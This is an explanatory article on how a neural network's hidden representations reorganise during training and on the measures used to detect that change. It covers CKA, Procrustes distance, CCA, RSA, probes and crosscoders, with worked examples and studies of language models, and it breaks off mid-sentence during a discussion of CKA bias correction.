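# How a neural network's hidden state reorganises when it learns a task, and how the change is measured

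## What the hidden state is, and what counts as its reorganisation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by an adjustable factor, called a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The hidden state is the list of activations at one layer for one input. It is called hidden because it lies between input and output and nobody prescribes its values. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, which also changes the hidden state that a given input produces.

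Learning a task can therefore rearrange a network's internals in ways that its answers do not reveal. Yang (2026) notes in *Feature Lottery?* that researchers usually notice such a rearrangement only afterwards, by testing the network with labelled data or by examining its internals once training is over. To detect it earlier, they need to define what counts as a rearrangement, because activations shift throughout training and much of that change may not matter.

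### Representations, checkpoints and probes

Because a single hidden state is uninformative, researchers run a fixed set of inputs through the network and stack the hidden states from one layer into a matrix R, with one row per input and one column per unit. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call this matrix the representation. If the layer has D units, each row of R is a point in D-dimensional space, so the matrix is also a cloud of points, one per input. The readout, the network's final layer, converts the hidden state below it into an answer.

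To follow the cloud over time, researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and run the same inputs through each one. They also repeat the training with different seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two seeds can produce networks that perform equally well but differ in every weight. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to Pythia, a public family of language models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Training was largely stable across these runs, with some exceptions.

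A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a frozen network's hidden states to find out what information a weighted sum of activations can recover. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool and found, in the networks it examined, that classes became easier to separate with each layer. A probe can do well on a task that the network still fails. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small networks on eight tasks, including sorting, addition and reversing a string of digits. One network, with 85 million weights, got no string entirely right at the last checkpoint before it learned to reverse five digits, yet a probe on its final layer recovered 77% of the individual output characters. Part of that gap may exist because the network was scored on whole strings and the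 probe on single characters. A probe also does some learning of its own. On the easy task of comparing two numbers, Billa's probes scored highly even on networks with random weights.

Most of the research concerns two kinds of network. A transformer, the design behind current language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a separate hidden state for every token at every layer. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. Each layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, from which the readout computes a probability for every possible next token. A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a single hidden state forward. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, write it as

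h_t = f_h(h_{t−1}, x_t),  y_t = f_y(h_t).

The update rule f_h combines the previous hidden state with the current input, and the output map f_y turns the new state into an answer. Both stay the same at every step of the sequence.

### Colour, shape and a quarter turn

In a simple example, a layer with two units receives four inputs: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Before learning, the first unit responds strongly to colour and the second responds weakly to shape. The network then learns to sort the inputs by shape. The table gives both units' activations for each input before and after learning. Its last column gives the activations from before learning, plotted as four points in a plane and rotated together by ninety degrees.

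| Input | Before learning | After learning shape | Before learning, turned by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) | (−0.5, 2) |
| Red circle | (2, −0.5) | (0.5, −2) | (0.5, 2) |
| Blue square | (−2, 0.5) | (−0.5, 2) | (−0.5, −2) |
| Blue circle | (−2, −0.5) | (−0.5, −2) | (0.5, −2) |

Before learning, the two red inputs lie 1 apart and the two squares 4 apart, so the cloud forms a red group and a blue group. After learning, the red inputs lie 4 apart and the squares 1 apart, so the groups are squares and circles. The quarter turn also changes all eight numbers, and by more in total than learning does (16 against 12), but it leaves the red inputs 1 apart and the squares 4 apart. The turned cloud occupies the same four positions as the learned one, with different inputs in them.

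The contrast can also be stated without coordinates, using the matrix S = RRᵀ. Each entry of S is the inner product of the hidden states for a pair of inputs, and it is large when the two states point the same way. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity matrix to describe a representation's geometry. A rotation replaces R by RQ, where QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so S is unchanged, because RQQᵀRᵀ = RRᵀ. Relabelling the units, which reorders the columns of R, is a special case of the same algebra. Multiplying every activation by a number a multiplies every entry of S by a² and keeps their proportions the same. Learning reverses the sign of some entries. The entry for the red square and the red circle goes from 3.75 to −3.75, and the entry for the two squares goes from −3.75 to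 3.75.

Reorganisation is a change in how the hidden states of different inputs relate to one another, or in the rule by which they evolve. A change counts only if relabelling, rotating or rescaling the units cannot undo it.

Rescaling here means multiplying all units by one common factor. The restriction matters because the change in the example is itself a stretch. Dividing the first unit by four and multiplying the second by four turns the colour groups into shape groups. Klabunde and colleagues recount a dispute over such stretches. Some researchers argue that they should count as no change, since the next linear layer can reverse them without affecting the output. Critics reply that training treats the stretched and unstretched versions differently, and that in a layer with more units than inputs the lenient rule would make all full-rank representations equivalent. The choice matters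 in practice because measures differ in whether they detect the stretch. In the example, a linear probe could recover both colour and shape perfectly before and after learning, so its accuracy would not change. The number of directions over which the cloud spreads would not change either, but some similarity scores that compare the two clouds input by input would detect the difference.

Rotation can also remove meaning from a representation. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which an axis has a fixed meaning, such as dark to bright, which is lost when the cloud is rotated. A network's output units also have fixed meanings, so swapping two of them swaps two answers.

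In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured how well probes could recover features from image classifiers before and after training. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In the upper layers of untrained networks, probes already recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. Training a network to classify one feature made that feature easier to recover, unless probe accuracy was already at its maximum, and made the others harder to recover, though accuracy stayed above chance. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour. In some layers of one network, shape became harder to recover than before training, even though it perfectly predicted the label.

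In a recurrent network, the rule that takes one hidden state to the next can also change. Two networks could have hidden states at the same four points on a circle, but each step might move the state a quarter of the way round in one network and halfway round in the other. No rotation or relabelling converts one rule into the other, because the first returns the state to its starting point after four steps and the second after two. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) compares networks on this principle. It approximates each update rule by a matrix A and treats A and CAC⁻¹ as the same rule whenever C is a rotation or a reflection.

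Van Rossem and Saxe studied how the rule a network uses changes as it learns parity, the task of reporting whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Partway through training, the hidden states formed a branching tree, with a different state for each string. States then merged until a finite set remained, with fixed transitions between them. At that point the network began to answer correctly on strings far longer than any it had trained on.

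### Weights, representation and behaviour

Weights, representation and behaviour (the outputs a network gives) usually change together during training, but they need not.

A network's weights can change without changing its activations. For example, if one pixel is black (value zero) in every image, the weights leading out of it have no effect on any activation.

A network's hidden representation can change while its behaviour stays the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed this for networks with two linear layers, where h = W₁x and y = W₂h. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes each hidden state from h to Qh but leaves every output the same. In the colour-and-shape example, a readout that multiplies the second unit by 2 before learning and by 0.5 afterwards gives +1 for squares and −1 for circles both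 times. The hidden state could therefore have reorganised in this way in a network that sorted by shape correctly throughout. Braun and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set.

Behaviour can also change without a change in the representation. After learning shape, the network in the example still encodes colour in its first unit, as ±0.5. A new readout that multiplies this unit by 2 sorts by colour without changing any hidden state.

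In nonlinear networks, too, the function a network computes does not determine its similarity matrix. For instance, adding a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero changes the matrix but not the output. Theiss and colleagues used changes of this kind to build networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. They also built networks with highly correlated matrices that compute different functions.

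These constructions show which states are possible, but ordinary training may never reach them. Braun and colleagues also prove that small random errors in the weights of a two-layer linear network do the least harm when the network minimises the sum of its squared activations and squared readout weights, and that the data then fully determine the similarity matrix. With the readouts given above, that sum is 21 for the colour-grouped state and 17.25 for the shape-grouped one. It would fall to 4 if the network stopped encoding colour and placed the shapes at about ±0.71. Training methods that favour small weights may have a similar effect, which would explain why representations so often come to resemble the task. It is therefore reasonable to expect a link between representation and task, but it needs evidence in each network.

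### Where the learning happens, and when

Researchers study how networks learn a task in three settings. The first is initial training, where the weights start at random values. The cloud already has some structure then, as the untrained image classifiers showed, so the baseline for comparison is the untrained network's state.

When a trained network learns a further task, it starts from the hidden state arrangement that earlier training produced. The new task may need little more than a new readout, as with colour in the example. If learning the new task changes the hidden state, performance on the old task may drop, because the old readout was fitted to the earlier arrangement.

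A language model can also learn a task from a prompt, the text it receives as input, while its weights stay fixed. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a square grid, took a random walk across it, and gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B the list of words visited. As the list grew, the arrangement of the words' hidden states came to resemble the grid, and the model put more probability on words that neighbour the current one. Prompt length takes the place of training steps in tracking this change. However, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), which builds on the same task, reports that models have difficulty using such representations.

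The point at which a network counts as having learned its task depends on the chosen measure of performance and threshold. Billa counts a task as acquired at the first checkpoint where accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three checkpoints in a row, and describes this definition as "simply a practical choice". Another option is the point where the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer passes the midpoint between its initial and final values. This criterion places learning 3 to 15 times earlier, when accuracy is typically between 0 and 15%.

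The choice of how to date acquisition can reverse the order of events. In the 85-million-weight network, the effective dimension of the hidden states (the number of directions over which they substantially spread) reached its low point before acquisition in 89% of the harder cases when Billa dated acquisition by accuracy, but in only 22% when Billa used the probability midpoint. The date also varies between random seeds, typically by 300 to 3,600 steps on the harder tasks.

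Dating the internal change also requires a criterion, either a threshold or a statistical search for change-points. Yang dates it to the step at which a cluster model attached to the hidden states becomes ready to split into separate clusters. In a network that showed grokking, meaning that it succeeded on unseen examples long after it succeeded on the training examples, this happened within about 40 steps, thousands of steps before accuracy on unseen examples changed. If the change were dated to when the clusters were visibly apart, it would come thousands of steps later, and most of its apparent lead over the change in behaviour would disappear.

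## Comparing the hidden state at two points in training

Any rule for dating an internal change requires a measure of how much the representation differs between two checkpoints. Every measure starts from the two checkpoints' representation matrices, R₁ and R₂, taken at the same layer and for the same inputs. For most measures, the researcher first centres each matrix by subtracting each unit's mean activation over the inputs, so that shifting all the activation vectors by the same amount does not count as a difference.

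Units keep their identity within a training run, so the simplest comparison is the cosine of the angle between each input's old and new hidden states. However, a rotation can change this cosine while leaving the distances between hidden states the same. In the colour-and-shape example, the quarter turn moves every hidden state by ninety degrees, so the cosine is 0 for all four inputs. Most measures are therefore designed to be unaffected by rotation, though they differ in which other transformations leave them unchanged.

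To make the differences easier to calculate, let colour be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let shape be +1 for squares and −1 for circles. Over the four inputs (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle), colour is the list (1, 1, −1, −1) and shape is (1, −1, 1, −1). The squared entries of each list sum to 4, and the inner product of the two lists is 0. Both lists average to 0, so centring changes nothing. The state was (2 × colour, 0.5 × shape) before learning and (0.5 × colour, 2 × shape) after.

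### Four measures and what each ignores

The most widely used measure for neural networks is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for this purpose. It first computes the similarity matrix RRᵀ at each checkpoint. It then treats the two matrices as two long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. For linear CKA, the usual version, this simplifies to

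CKA(R₁, R₂) = ‖R₂ᵀR₁‖²_F / (‖R₁ᵀR₁‖_F × ‖R₂ᵀR₂‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. In the example, R₁ᵀR₁ has 16 and 1 on its diagonal, R₂ᵀR₂ has 1 and 16, and R₂ᵀR₁ has 4 and 4, with zeros elsewhere. CKA is therefore (16 + 16) / (√257 × √257), or about 0.125. Rotating the cloud, relabelling the units or multiplying all activations by one factor leaves CKA unchanged, and these are the changes that do not count as reorganisation. Stretching one direction more than another does alter it.

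Procrustes distance rotates one cloud until it fits the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Klabunde and colleagues give it as

d(R₁, R₂) = min ‖R₁Q − R₂‖_F = √(‖R₁‖²_F + ‖R₂‖²_F − 2‖R₁ᵀR₂‖_*).

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and ‖·‖_*, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This distance does not change when the hidden state is rotated or its units are relabelled, but it does depend on scale, so it grows if training only enlarges every activation by the same factor. The angular version does not depend on scale either. It is the angle whose cosine is ‖R₁ᵀR₂‖_* / (‖R₁‖_F ‖R₂‖_F), which is called the normalised Bures similarity. Unlike CKA, both versions are true distances, so a researcher can add up the steps between successive checkpoints and compare the total with the direct distance from first to last.

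Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units at one checkpoint and a weighted sum of the units at the other that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs:

ρ₁ = max corr(R₁w, R₂v).

CCA then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and repeats this until no directions remain. The usual score is the average of the correlations between the paired sums. Invertible linear transformations, including stretches, don't change this score, so the change from colour groups to shape groups gets a perfect score of 1.

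Kornblith and colleagues prove that this leniency makes CCA uninformative when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. The version of Pythia with one billion weights has 2,048 units in each hidden state, so on 2,000 inputs CCA would typically rate any two of its checkpoints as identical. Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the relative amount of spread along each direction is informative, because networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components (the directions along which a cloud spreads most). In their tests, CKA could match corresponding layers of such networks, but the measures based on CCA could not. A variant called singular vector CCA first discards the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the total.

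Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Like CKA, it compares the inputs in pairs, but it leaves open how to score a pair and how to compare the resulting lists:

RSA(R₁, R₂) = s_out(v(S₁), v(S₂)).

Here S holds the chosen similarity or distance for every pair of inputs at one checkpoint, v lists the value for each pair once, and s_out is usually a rank correlation. These choices determine which changes to the hidden state affect the RSA score. The original form correlates two inputs' activations across the units, and Klabunde and colleagues list it as unaffected by relabelling and rescaling but not by rotation. If RSA uses ordinary distances between the inputs instead, rotation doesn't affect the score either.

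The table applies the four measures to four changes. The Procrustes column shows the angle as a score, where 1 means identical and 0 means a right angle. RSA uses distances and a rank correlation, so its score can be negative.

| Change in the hidden state | Linear CKA | Angular Procrustes score | Mean canonical correlation | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn of the whole cloud | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
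| (2 × colour, 0.5 × shape) to (0.5 × colour, 2 × shape) | 0.125 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (3 × colour, 0) to (3 × colour, 1 × shape) | 0.994 | 0.80 | 1 or 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Colour alone to shape alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

### A small direction that carries the new task

The third row shows that the score can be close to 1 even when the network has learned a task between the two checkpoints. At the first checkpoint the hidden state is (3 × colour, 0). The two red inputs have identical hidden states, and so do the two blue inputs, so no probe can distinguish a square from a circle. At the second checkpoint the state is (3 × colour, 1 × shape), and the sign of the second unit gives the shape without error.

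The matrix R₁ᵀR₁ has a single non-zero entry, 3² × 4 = 36. R₂ᵀR₂ has the same 36 for colour and 1² × 4 = 4 for shape. R₂ᵀR₁ again has only the 36, since the earlier state contains nothing that shape could match. Therefore

CKA = 36² / (36 × √(36² + 4²)) = 1,296 / (36 × 36.22) ≈ 0.994.

If the state goes from colour alone to shape alone, R₂ᵀR₁ contains only the inner product of colour and shape, which is 0, so CKA is 0 at any strength. Shape goes from unreadable to perfectly readable in both cases, but CKA differs because the network keeps its large colour direction in only one of them.

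For a colour strength a and a new shape strength b, CKA is 1/√(1 + (b/a)⁴). Because of the fourth power, small additions barely lower it. With a colour strength of 3, shape would need a strength of about 2.1 to bring CKA below 0.9. Angular Procrustes is the angle whose cosine is 1/√(1 + (b/a)²). For a colour strength of 3 and a shape strength of 1, the cosine is 0.949 and the angle is 18 degrees.

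CCA and RSA also have problems with this case. The earlier state varies along only one direction, which CCA matches perfectly, so the average correlation is 1 over that direction or 0.5 over both units. If the earlier state held even a faint trace of shape, CCA would find two perfect correlations and its score would show no change. RSA falls to 0.87 because colour alone leaves ties among the distances, and any shape signal breaks them, so even a shape strength of 0.01 would give the same value. With an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation, RSA would be 0.998.

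Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived the general rule. They took a dataset, replaced one principal component with random noise of the same variance and calculated how far each score would fall. If λᵢ is the variance along component i, up to a common factor, and component k is the one replaced, then

CKA ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²  and  normalised Bures similarity ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ.

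CKA thus depends on the square of the lost variance, and Bures similarity on the variance itself. In the example, suppose the network replaces shape with the product of colour and shape, which is +1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for the other two inputs. The product is uncorrelated with both colour and shape, so a linear probe can no longer separate squares from circles. The variances of colour and shape are in the proportion 36 to 4, so CKA is 1,296/1,312, or 0.988, and Bures similarity is 36/40, or 0.9.

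Cloos and colleagues also tested the measures on recordings from monkeys' brains in five experiments. They started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to make them more similar to a recording, checking along the way whether a classifier could recover the task variables. In one experiment, where the monkeys attended to either the colour or the motion of moving dots, the score at which the artificial data carried most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. In another experiment of the same kind, CKA came close to its maximum while the artificial data still carried less task information than the recording. There is therefore no general threshold for a good score. Random data with the same distribution of variances produced nearly the same curves, which suggests that the effect comes from the measures rather than from something specific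 to brains. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure does not separate the effects of the measure from those of the optimiser.

Directions with little variance can still carry signal. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) compared brain scans of different people and found reliable shared structure in a long tail of low-variance dimensions. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) was effectively insensitive to the structure they shared beyond the first ten components.

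Cloos and colleagues found, in the recording where they tested this, that a high angular Procrustes score guarantees a high CKA, but not the reverse. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that near-perfect linear CKA guarantees a correspondingly good Procrustes fit once scale is free to vary. The colour-and-shape formulas show how both results can be true. As b shrinks, both scores approach 1, but CKA does so much faster. A CKA of 0.994 still allows a Procrustes angle of 18 degrees, so CKA must be even closer to 1 to guarantee a close fit.

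Weighting by variance can also cause the opposite error, in which a large change unrelated to the task dominates the score. *Contravariance Theory* splits the similarity matrix into a core that the task requires and a remainder that it does not, and raw RSA and CKA respond to both. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows this in a simulation. As task-irrelevant fluctuations shared by two systems grew stronger, RSA soon reflected them more than the task. A measure restricted to the task-relevant dimensions was largely unaffected.

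Measured similarity also depends on the choice of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets and found that the similarity of a given pair of models could vary considerably between datasets, most of all for pairs with intermediate scores. A researcher who knows which feature to look for can use this dependence by choosing inputs that differ only in that feature. If the inputs in the example are only the red square and the red circle, colour no longer varies. Their two hidden states coincide at the first checkpoint and lie 2 apart at the second, so the only change left to measure is the growth of shape. Plain Procrustes distance can measure it, but CKA is undefined because the hidden states at the first checkpoint have no spread, which makes its denominator zero.

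Researchers can also use linear regression to predict each checkpoint's hidden states from the other's, which takes little compute. In the example, the later state predicts the earlier one perfectly, while the earlier state explains only 36/40, or 90%, of the variance in the later one. This asymmetry indicates that the network has added something and lost nothing, which a symmetric score cannot show. The regression score still depends on variance, however, so a new direction ten times weaker would barely affect it. Researchers who expect a particular task variable to appear should therefore also train a probe for it at each checkpoint. CKA also tends to be too high when there are few inputs relative to units, which is one reason these scores need statistical tests.

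### Following individual features

Researchers must know what to look for before they can use a probe, and a similarity score does not identify which directions changed. Dictionary methods try to avoid both limits. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each entry a feature and interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most. Two autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce dictionaries whose entries are not matched to each other, so researchers cannot directly follow a feature from one checkpoint to the other.

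Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note that they describe as preliminary, introduced a variant that learns one dictionary for several sources at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used it to follow language models through training, as did *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). For a token whose hidden state at checkpoint c is x_c, the crosscoder of Bayazit and colleagues computes

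f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b_enc),  x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c.

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f holds the activation of every feature and is the same for all checkpoints. Each feature i has a separate direction d_i^c at each checkpoint, however, and the length of that direction shows how strongly the feature contributes there. Training minimises

Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖d_i^c‖.

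The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty with weight λ, keeps the number of active features small.

Researchers compare two checkpoints by dividing each feature's length at the later checkpoint by the sum of its lengths at both. A ratio of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong at both checkpoints, and a ratio of 1 means it exists only at the later one. In the colour-and-shape example, an ideal crosscoder would give the colour features a ratio of 0.5 and the shape features a ratio of 1, isolating the change that lowered CKA by only 0.006.

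### Grammar in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM

Bayazit and colleagues studied how three language models with about a billion weights each learned subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The octopi". They tested Pythia and OLMo in English and BLOOM in several languages.

The researchers chose checkpoints by tracking task accuracy and the cosine similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints. In Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, with a smaller step at 1 billion, and the activations changed markedly over the same period. They therefore selected the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (the end of training). For OLMo they chose 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, and for BLOOM 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion. In OLMo, activations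 kept changing long after accuracy had largely levelled off at 33 billion tokens. Plain cosine similarity also changes when activations rotate, so a change in it does not by itself establish a reorganisation.

They then trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints, using the middle layer and 400 million tokens of each model's own training data. To connect features to grammar, they estimated how much setting each feature's activation to zero would change log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb). A positive change means that the feature supports the correct answer. They approximated this effect from gradients because computing it separately for every feature would be slow. A feature's relative indirect effect, or RelIE, is the size of its effect at one checkpoint divided by the sum of its effect sizes at all the checkpoints compared.

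In Pythia, many of the features that mattered at 1 billion tokens detected particular pieces of words, such as the ending "-ans", and most of these later lost influence. By 4 billion tokens the model had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers", with RelIE shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at the 1, 4 and 286 billion checkpoints. A feature for prepositions had almost all of its effect at the end of training (0.00, 0.01 and 0.99). The most influential features mostly persisted from 4 billion tokens to the end, but many were specific to one of these two checkpoints, even though the model was about equally accurate at both. A few changed in more unusual ways. A detector of the word "woman" lost most of its influence by 4 billion tokens and then regained some of it, with shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34.

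Early in training, BLOOM had several features that served a single language, such as a detector for English main verbs. Later checkpoints had more features that worked across languages, such as one for relative pronouns. For number agreement, the overlap between different languages' ten most influential features dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the others, and most of the features Hindi shared with them detected punctuation and brackets.

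As a check, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most influential features one at a time and measured the effect on the model's choice of verb. The ratio of a feature's measured effects at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation with RelIE of 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. Its correlations with the ratio of lengths were lower, at 0.787 and 0.843. This is good evidence that the gradient approximation works and that length alone is a poorer guide to a feature's role in the task. It is weaker evidence about the network itself, because the estimate and the check both use the crosscoder's features, which may divide up the hidden state differently from the way the network uses it.

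### What a crosscoder can invent or miss

A crosscoder can make a feature the model already had look new. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced this error to the L1 penalty and identified two ways it arises.

They call the first one "complete shrinkage". Suppose a feature contributes 0.2 to the hidden state at an early checkpoint and 1 at a later one, and the penalty weight is 0.5. The crosscoder is trained to find the contribution p that minimises (0.2 − p)² + 0.5p at the early checkpoint and (1 − p)² + 0.5p at the later one. The best values are 0 and 0.75. The ratio of lengths is then 1, as if the feature had been absent at the early checkpoint, when it had actually been present and grown fivefold.

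In the second, latent decoupling, the earlier network does encode the concept, but the crosscoder reconstructs it there from other features. For instance, the crosscoder might use separate entries for "red square" and "blue square" at the early checkpoint, but a single entry for "square" at the later one. "Square" would then look like a new concept, although the earlier hidden state already distinguished squares from circles.

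Minder and colleagues tested for these errors by scaling each supposedly new feature to best fit the old model's activations, doing the same for the new model, and dividing the first scaling factor by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They compared the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 features that appeared to belong only to the chat model, but most showed one error or the other. A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, with no penalty on length, largely avoided both errors.

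Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders with the L1 penalty. RelIE does not remove the problem, since a feature whose length has shrunk to zero at a checkpoint cannot affect the output there. Some features that seem to appear late in Pythia may therefore have been present earlier in a weaker or more scattered form. The broad shift from word pieces to grammatical categories rests on many features, so it is less vulnerable to this error than the date at which any single feature appears. Features that belong to only one model may also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report preliminary results in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* in which such features tended to be active very often and to respond to several unrelated things.

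Crosscoders also miss some of the information in the hidden state. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's middle-layer states with the three-way crosscoder's reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The reconstructions therefore left out more of what the model used for prediction as training progressed. A comparison of three checkpoints also cannot show when, between 4 and 286 billion tokens, a feature appeared.

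The ratio of lengths also doesn't measure direction. If the directions for colour and shape turned towards each other while keeping their lengths, the cloud would reorganise but every ratio would stay the same. The ratios can also change without any reorganisation, because scaling all the activations by the same factor changes every ratio. Minder and colleagues observed this kind of change in Gemma, whose chat version has larger activations overall.

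| Method | What it detects | What it overlooks or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Changes in the large directions that separate inputs | New low-variance directions, even when they carry the whole task |
| Procrustes distance | Changes in arrangement, with more weight on small directions than CKA; the plain version also detects rescaling | Which feature changed, and whether it matters to the task |
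| Canonical correlation | Directions gained or lost outright | Any stretch, and every difference when units outnumber inputs |
| Representational similarity analysis | Changes in the pattern or ranking of distances between inputs | Depends on the chosen distance; shared variation unrelated to the task can dominate |
| Crosscoder | Individual features that grow, persist or fade | Whatever it fails to reconstruct; can present weak or differently encoded old features as new |

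## Telling a real change from noise

The measures described so far report some difference between almost any two checkpoints, because the weights keep moving for as long as training continues. To claim that the hidden state reorganised when the network learned a task, a researcher has to rule out duller explanations. Four checks do this:

1. Does the change exceed the error that comes from using a finite set of inputs?
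2. Does it exceed the ordinary drift of training and the variation between seeds?
3. Is it absent from control runs, in which the network cannot learn the task or never meets it?
4. Does altering the changed part of the hidden state alter the network's behaviour?

A change in hidden states can repeat across training runs without being specific to what the model learned. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) followed the loops in the cloud of hidden states while the language model Gemma-3-1B trained on several objectives. The loops changed in an early burst that took nearly the same course in all three seeds, so it was not an accident of one run. But the burst also took nearly the same course for every objective. The differences between objectives stayed within the null distribution, the values the measurement would take if the objective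 made no difference, so the burst gives no evidence that the model learned one objective rather than another.

### The small-sample bias of CKA

Measuring with a finite set of inputs causes random scatter, which varies between samples of inputs, and can also cause bias, which pushes every measurement in the same direction. CKA is heavily biased when there are few inputs.

Suppose two representations have n inputs and p units each, and every activation is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The representations are unrelated, so their CKA, the cosine between their similarity matrices flattened into vectors, should be 0. Each diagonal entry of these matrices is the inner product of a hidden state with itself, a sum of p squares, so it is about p. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two independent hidden states, so it averages 0 and its square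 averages p.

When the two lists are multiplied together entry by entry, the n diagonal positions contribute about p² each, and the off-diagonal products average out to 0. The total is np². The squared length of each list is about np² from the diagonal plus n²p from the roughly n² other entries. The cosine is therefore

CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (p + n).

With 4,096 units (p) and 200 inputs (n), two unrelated representations have a biased centered kernel alignment of about 0.95. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an older approximation for representations of equal width, p/(p + n + 1), which gives almost the same result. In a simulation with 8,192 units and 200 inputs, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, obtained 0.976, as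 the formula predicts. Reducing the bias to 0.05 takes 19 inputs per unit, or nearly 78,000 inputs for a layer of 4,096 units.

Real hidden states vary more along some directions than others, which reduces the bias. If λᵢ is the variance along component i, the same calculation replaces p with (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which is one formula for the effective dimension. A layer of 4,096 units with an effective dimension of 50 would have a bias of about 0.2 on 200 inputs. The bias can therefore change during training as the effective dimension changes, even if the researcher measures the same layer on the same inputs throughout. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a representation raised its CKA with another. The bias explains this odd result, because noise spreads the representation over more directions and so raises its effective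 dimension.

The main danger in a study of change is that the bias hides the change. If two Gaussian representations have a true CKA of c, the measured score is about c + (1 − c) × p/(p + n). With p = 4,096 units and n = 200 inputs, a reorganisation that lowers the true score from 1 to 0.25 lowers the measured score only from 1 to 0.965. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that if the number of inputs stays fixed while the layer grows wider, the measured CKA of two partly related representations tends to 1, however weak the relation.

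The bias comes from the diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself and so carry no information about how different inputs relate. The debiased estimator sets them to zero. If K and L are the two similarity matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and **1** is a column of ones, it computes

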